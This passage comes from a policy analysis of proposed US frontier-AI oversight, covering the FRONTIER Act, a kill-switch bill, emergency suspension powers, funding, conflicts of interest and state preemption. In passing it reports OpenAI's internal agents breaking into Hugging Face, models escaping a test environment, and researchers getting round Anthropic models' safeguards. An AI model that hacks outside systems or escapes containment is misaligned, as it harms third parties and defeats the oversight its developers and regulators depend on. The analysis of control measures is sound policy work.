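Fixed terms offer little protection against a dismissal like Burns's in the United States today. Thomas explains that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Requiring the president to give reasons may not help much either. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before dismissing an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

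Thomas therefore sees a private board as the best protection against the president. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, but each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. This approval rule is a mistake if the aim is to prevent capture, because industry governors could block any candidate who seemed likely to be tough on them.

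Funding set by law does more against industry pressure than voluntary contributions do. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in law. If those companies took in $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise:

0.0005 × $300 billion = $150 million

That is ten times CAISSI's funding for 2026, and no developer could withhold payment over a bad result. But the levy would spread the cost less widely than it seems to, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

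A levy also doesn't stop a politically appointed head from refusing the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by Trump, requested no money for the next quarter. The minimum in Thomas's proposal would help only if the law made the payment automatic.

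A duty to publish would have applied directly to what happened at CAISI in June. A law could, for example, require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days, state how many findings it had withheld and name who asked for each omission. Officials could still break that law, but everyone would see that they had missed the deadline. To handle dangerous details, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest publishing ratings, giving the developer confidential findings and covering the most sensitive abilities in classified reports.

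The accounting board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. An AI unit could do the same over a shorter period, which would give developers time to repair a safeguard and a reason to do it quickly. But developers who share models voluntarily might share less if they expected bad publicity, so a duty to publish works best alongside a legal right of access.

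Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a regulator and the industry. A long wait before joining a unit would make hiring harder, because many of the best testers, including two of UK AISI's leading figures, come from developers. It makes more sense to let them join but keep them off their former employer's models for a year or two. It also makes sense to restrict what they do after they leave, because a tester who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason to go easy on it.

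Restrictions on leaving can put off recruits who already accept lower pay, but a unit could compensate them. If ten senior people left UK AISI each year and it paid each of them £145,000 a year for a six-month wait, the bill would be:

10 × £145,000 × 0.5 = £725,000

This is about 1.2% of the institute's £60 million budget. A waiting period might also have made it harder for KPMG to get the secret inspection lists, because some of the information came from people it had just hired.

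Disclosure of shareholdings matters because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which a former employee may still own after joining a unit. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but it doesn't cover the staff of a private standards body. Disclosing a tester's shares doesn't remove the incentive to favour the company that issued them. Keeping the tester away from that company's models helps only partly, because failing a rival's model could raise the value of the same shares. There are few frontier developers, so a unit should require its evaluators and board members to sell their shares in all of them, or to hand any they can't yet sell to an independent trustee.

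## Should there be a new agency, or more power for existing ones?

Most American proposals for regulating frontier models would put a new office inside an existing department. Congress has passed none of them. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The proposals in Congress

Two House members from opposite parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, wrote the most detailed plans. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would write CAISI into law and make developers hire licensed private auditors. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* puts CAISI's funding under the draft at $300 million. Over three years, that is $100 million a year, ten times its present funding.

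In July they introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee.

Senators have proposed both approaches. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to frontier models but no power to stop a release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), Maria Cantwell's framework relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute. Bernie Sanders wants a new department and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

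| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main powers | Penalties, state law and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | CAISI, under a director whom the commerce secretary appoints | Evaluate models, review audit reports and write voluntary standards | Blocks state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints | Write binding rules, license auditors and receive incident reports; the secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; blocks state rules on frontier safety |
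| Secure AI Development Act | The NSA, with an AI Risk Board at NIST | See models at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models | Companies must build the means to do so |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, working with other agencies | Write enforceable standards; no release until an independent audit confirms that a model meets them | Separate standards for open-source models |
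| Sanders's bill | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Police the industry | Permanent ban on superintelligence |

The figure for Warner's penalties comes from PolicyRisk's summary of the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

Other proposals include an AI Safety Board, from Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, and an independent commission, which Representative Ro Khanna has called for. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

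The choice of department affects what a unit can do well. The Energy Department has national laboratories with supercomputers and staff cleared for weapons work. NIST has long experience writing technical standards, and companies cooperate with it partly because it can't punish them. Cantwell's plan would make NIST's standards binding, which could make companies less willing to cooperate.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

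The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model they deploy. The second tier covers developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent compliance audit every year. Developers in the top tier, which covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed auditor that can see unredacted records at any time.

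These tiers leave a gap. A laboratory that spends $5 billion on training but has no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. If it kept its models inside the company, it wouldn't have to publish a report on them either.

The licensed auditor has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either the benefits or the risk. The bill still gives auditors a reason to be strict, because an auditor loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. It can keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

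The bill gives much less detail about the office that would run all this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors. In November Trahan proposed revisions that include an Office of AI Security.

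### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debates, the White House has set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the president. It launched in early October to put a September accord into practice, Vinh Nguyen writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed to the accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised to strengthen their internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight.

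The task force should finish its first review in mid-February 2027, after a new Congress has taken office. Nguyen expects it to let the industry lead on safety, offer voluntary guidance to a self-regulatory organisation, and consider whether the government needs new powers to enforce that organisation's decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, knows this model well because he oversaw FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, when he chaired the SEC.

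Nguyen supports the general approach but thinks nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He suggests that a national laboratory such as Sandia help decide which security risks to measure, and that civil-society groups nominate an organisation to speak for the public on harms such as privacy violations. He would also give hospitals, banks and other users of frontier AI a category of membership in the industry body. If the body rejected their advice, they could take the disagreement to a government overseer.

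This arrangement can start work sooner than an agency because it needs no legislation, but it is also easier to abandon. Breaking the accord carries no fine, developers outside the six have made no commitments, and a later president could close the task force.

### What a new agency would solve

One argument for a new agency is that too few people can test frontier models for every regulator to have its own team. Suppose ten federal regulators each wanted two specialists in four fields, such as cybersecurity and biology:

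10 × 2 × 4 = 80 people

A central body with four specialists in each field would need only 16 people, and they would see more models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that doesn't yet exist, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

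But this is an argument for pooling experts, which an existing body could do. The House Science Committee (2026) would put a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have CAISI help other agencies run their own evaluations.

A new agency could also give the public and developers one office to hold responsible. In the summer of 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department each had a say over new models, and in August five senators complained about how the government was handling them. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the oversight as unpredictable and the standards as opaque.

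A new agency would end the division of responsibility only if Congress also took powers away from existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed all or part of 22 federal bodies in 2003, but the FBI and CIA stayed outside it, so responsibility for stopping terrorism remained divided. An AI agency would likewise have to share its work with the NSA, which holds the classified tests, and the FTC, which enforces consumer law.

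The best argument for a new agency is that some risks fall outside every sector regulator's responsibility. When OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, no medical device or bank was involved. Giving the FDA more staff wouldn't have helped, because a research model that attacks a software company is outside its field. Some part of government needs a clear legal duty to oversee what frontier developers do before they sell anything. Congress would have to write that duty into law, whether it went to a new agency or an office in an existing department.

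### What a new agency could make worse

Duplication is a serious problem if the agency regulates every use of AI, but a much smaller one if it covers only frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act takes the narrower approach and leaves others to regulate particular uses.

Opponents of a new agency also warn of delay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over work from seven federal agencies, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. The EU AI Office took about two years to reach 140 staff. But using an existing department might save less time than it seems. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have at least a year after the law passed to publish their safety frameworks and get their first compliance audit. The under secretary would still have to hire people and consult the public on new rules.

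Staff shortages can also weaken a rule after it takes effect. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if it misses the deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore let models through untested. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports Schatz's argument that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens, which applies equally to a new agency and an existing one.

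Critics of a single agency also worry that companies or politicians would need to capture only one office. The White House's treatment of CAISI gives reason for this concern. But having several regulators doesn't guarantee independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurer AIG owned a savings bank, which put the whole group under the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office failed to control the risky contracts that nearly destroyed AIG, and Congress later abolished it.

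The choice of host agency can itself create a conflict of interest. The June draft would have CAISI "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and also measure its national security risks. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split it in 1974 after critics argued that promotion weakened the safety work. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, so a regulator there would need its own budget and a legal right to publish findings that embarrass the industry.

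AI rules become outdated quickly, but this is more a reason to let experts update them than a reason to avoid an agency. The FRONTIER Act only partly allows this, since the under secretary can raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so officials may well need to lower it, and they would have to ask Congress to do so.

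### A central team of experts for other regulators

One compromise is to leave legal authority with existing regulators and create a central team to test models for them. The FDA and a bank examiner could both consult the team about the agent in the earlier insulin example. Because the team would test the whole agent, it might catch mistakes that spread from one field to another. Ireland plans something similar with its AI Office.

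The weakness of this approach is that regulators can ignore advice, as seems to have happened to CAISI's work on Anthropic's models. American transport law has a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. Congress could require the same of a regulator that receives a warning about an AI model.

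A central team also can't cover developers unless someone has authority over them. For example, it would have had nobody to advise about OpenAI's internal agents. This compromise therefore works much better for deployers, who already have regulators, than for frontier developers.

### Emergency powers to stop a model

Some lawmakers in both parties want a legal way to stop a dangerous model. The government already used export controls to stop Anthropic's models in June. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that researchers had found ways round the models' safeguards.

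The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a procedure, described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.

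This provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court. A company that defied a final order for its full term could owe, for a single continuing violation:

90 days × $10 million = $900 million

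Wilful violations would also be crimes. These penalties are large enough to matter even to a frontier developer, and the time limits protect companies better than the June controls did.

The bill also bars federal officials from restricting a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a similar proposal from Anthropic that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. An administration might still get around such a limit by using export controls and giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign users.

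The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security instead. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Congress couldn't simply pass both bills as they stand, because the FRONTIER Act's procedure is meant to be the only one. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act would also require companies to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. This requirement is useful because a legal order can't stop hundreds of agents spread across a company's servers if nobody there knows how to stop them.

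Emergency powers have a high threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary would have struggled to show such a risk when OpenAI noticed models escaping a test environment in late May. For lesser dangers, the bill relies mostly on fines, audits and corrective action that auditors recommend. The EU can ask a developer to fix a model and fine it for ignoring the request, which would have suited the May escapes better than a national emergency order.

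Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to fill part of this gap. After the Hugging Face attack, he sought to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### The fight over state laws

People who otherwise agree about AI safety are divided over whether federal law should preempt state laws. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules, or it can stop states from going further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive had called the ban "too blunt".

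The White House still wants to limit state regulation of AI. Its March 2026 framework says states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Senator Schatz and other senators want to repeal Trump's executive order against state AI laws, Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* reports.

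The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. It would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The law firm DLA Piper thought the draft could also displace three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

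Safety groups objected to the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said this didn't justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

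The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of what the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" could be read as protecting existing laws. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

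That change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. So does Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, in a statement that Capitol Releases republished. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, still objects. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft included a section protecting them from retaliation.

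In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Knowledge asked the Senate for minimum federal standards instead. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), calls for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. That same week, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Senators from both parties had hoped to introduce a safety bill within days, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

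The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York copied California's main definitions. It would be stronger if New York's new office wrote detailed rules that departed from California's. States also try out ideas that Congress can later borrow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states laboratories of democracy. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles California's.

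If the FRONTIER Act preempted state law as soon as it was enacted, developers could stop publishing the safety frameworks that state law requires up to a year before the federal duty began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect. It could also make preemption depend on funding, so that states would regain their powers if Congress let the new federal office run out of money.
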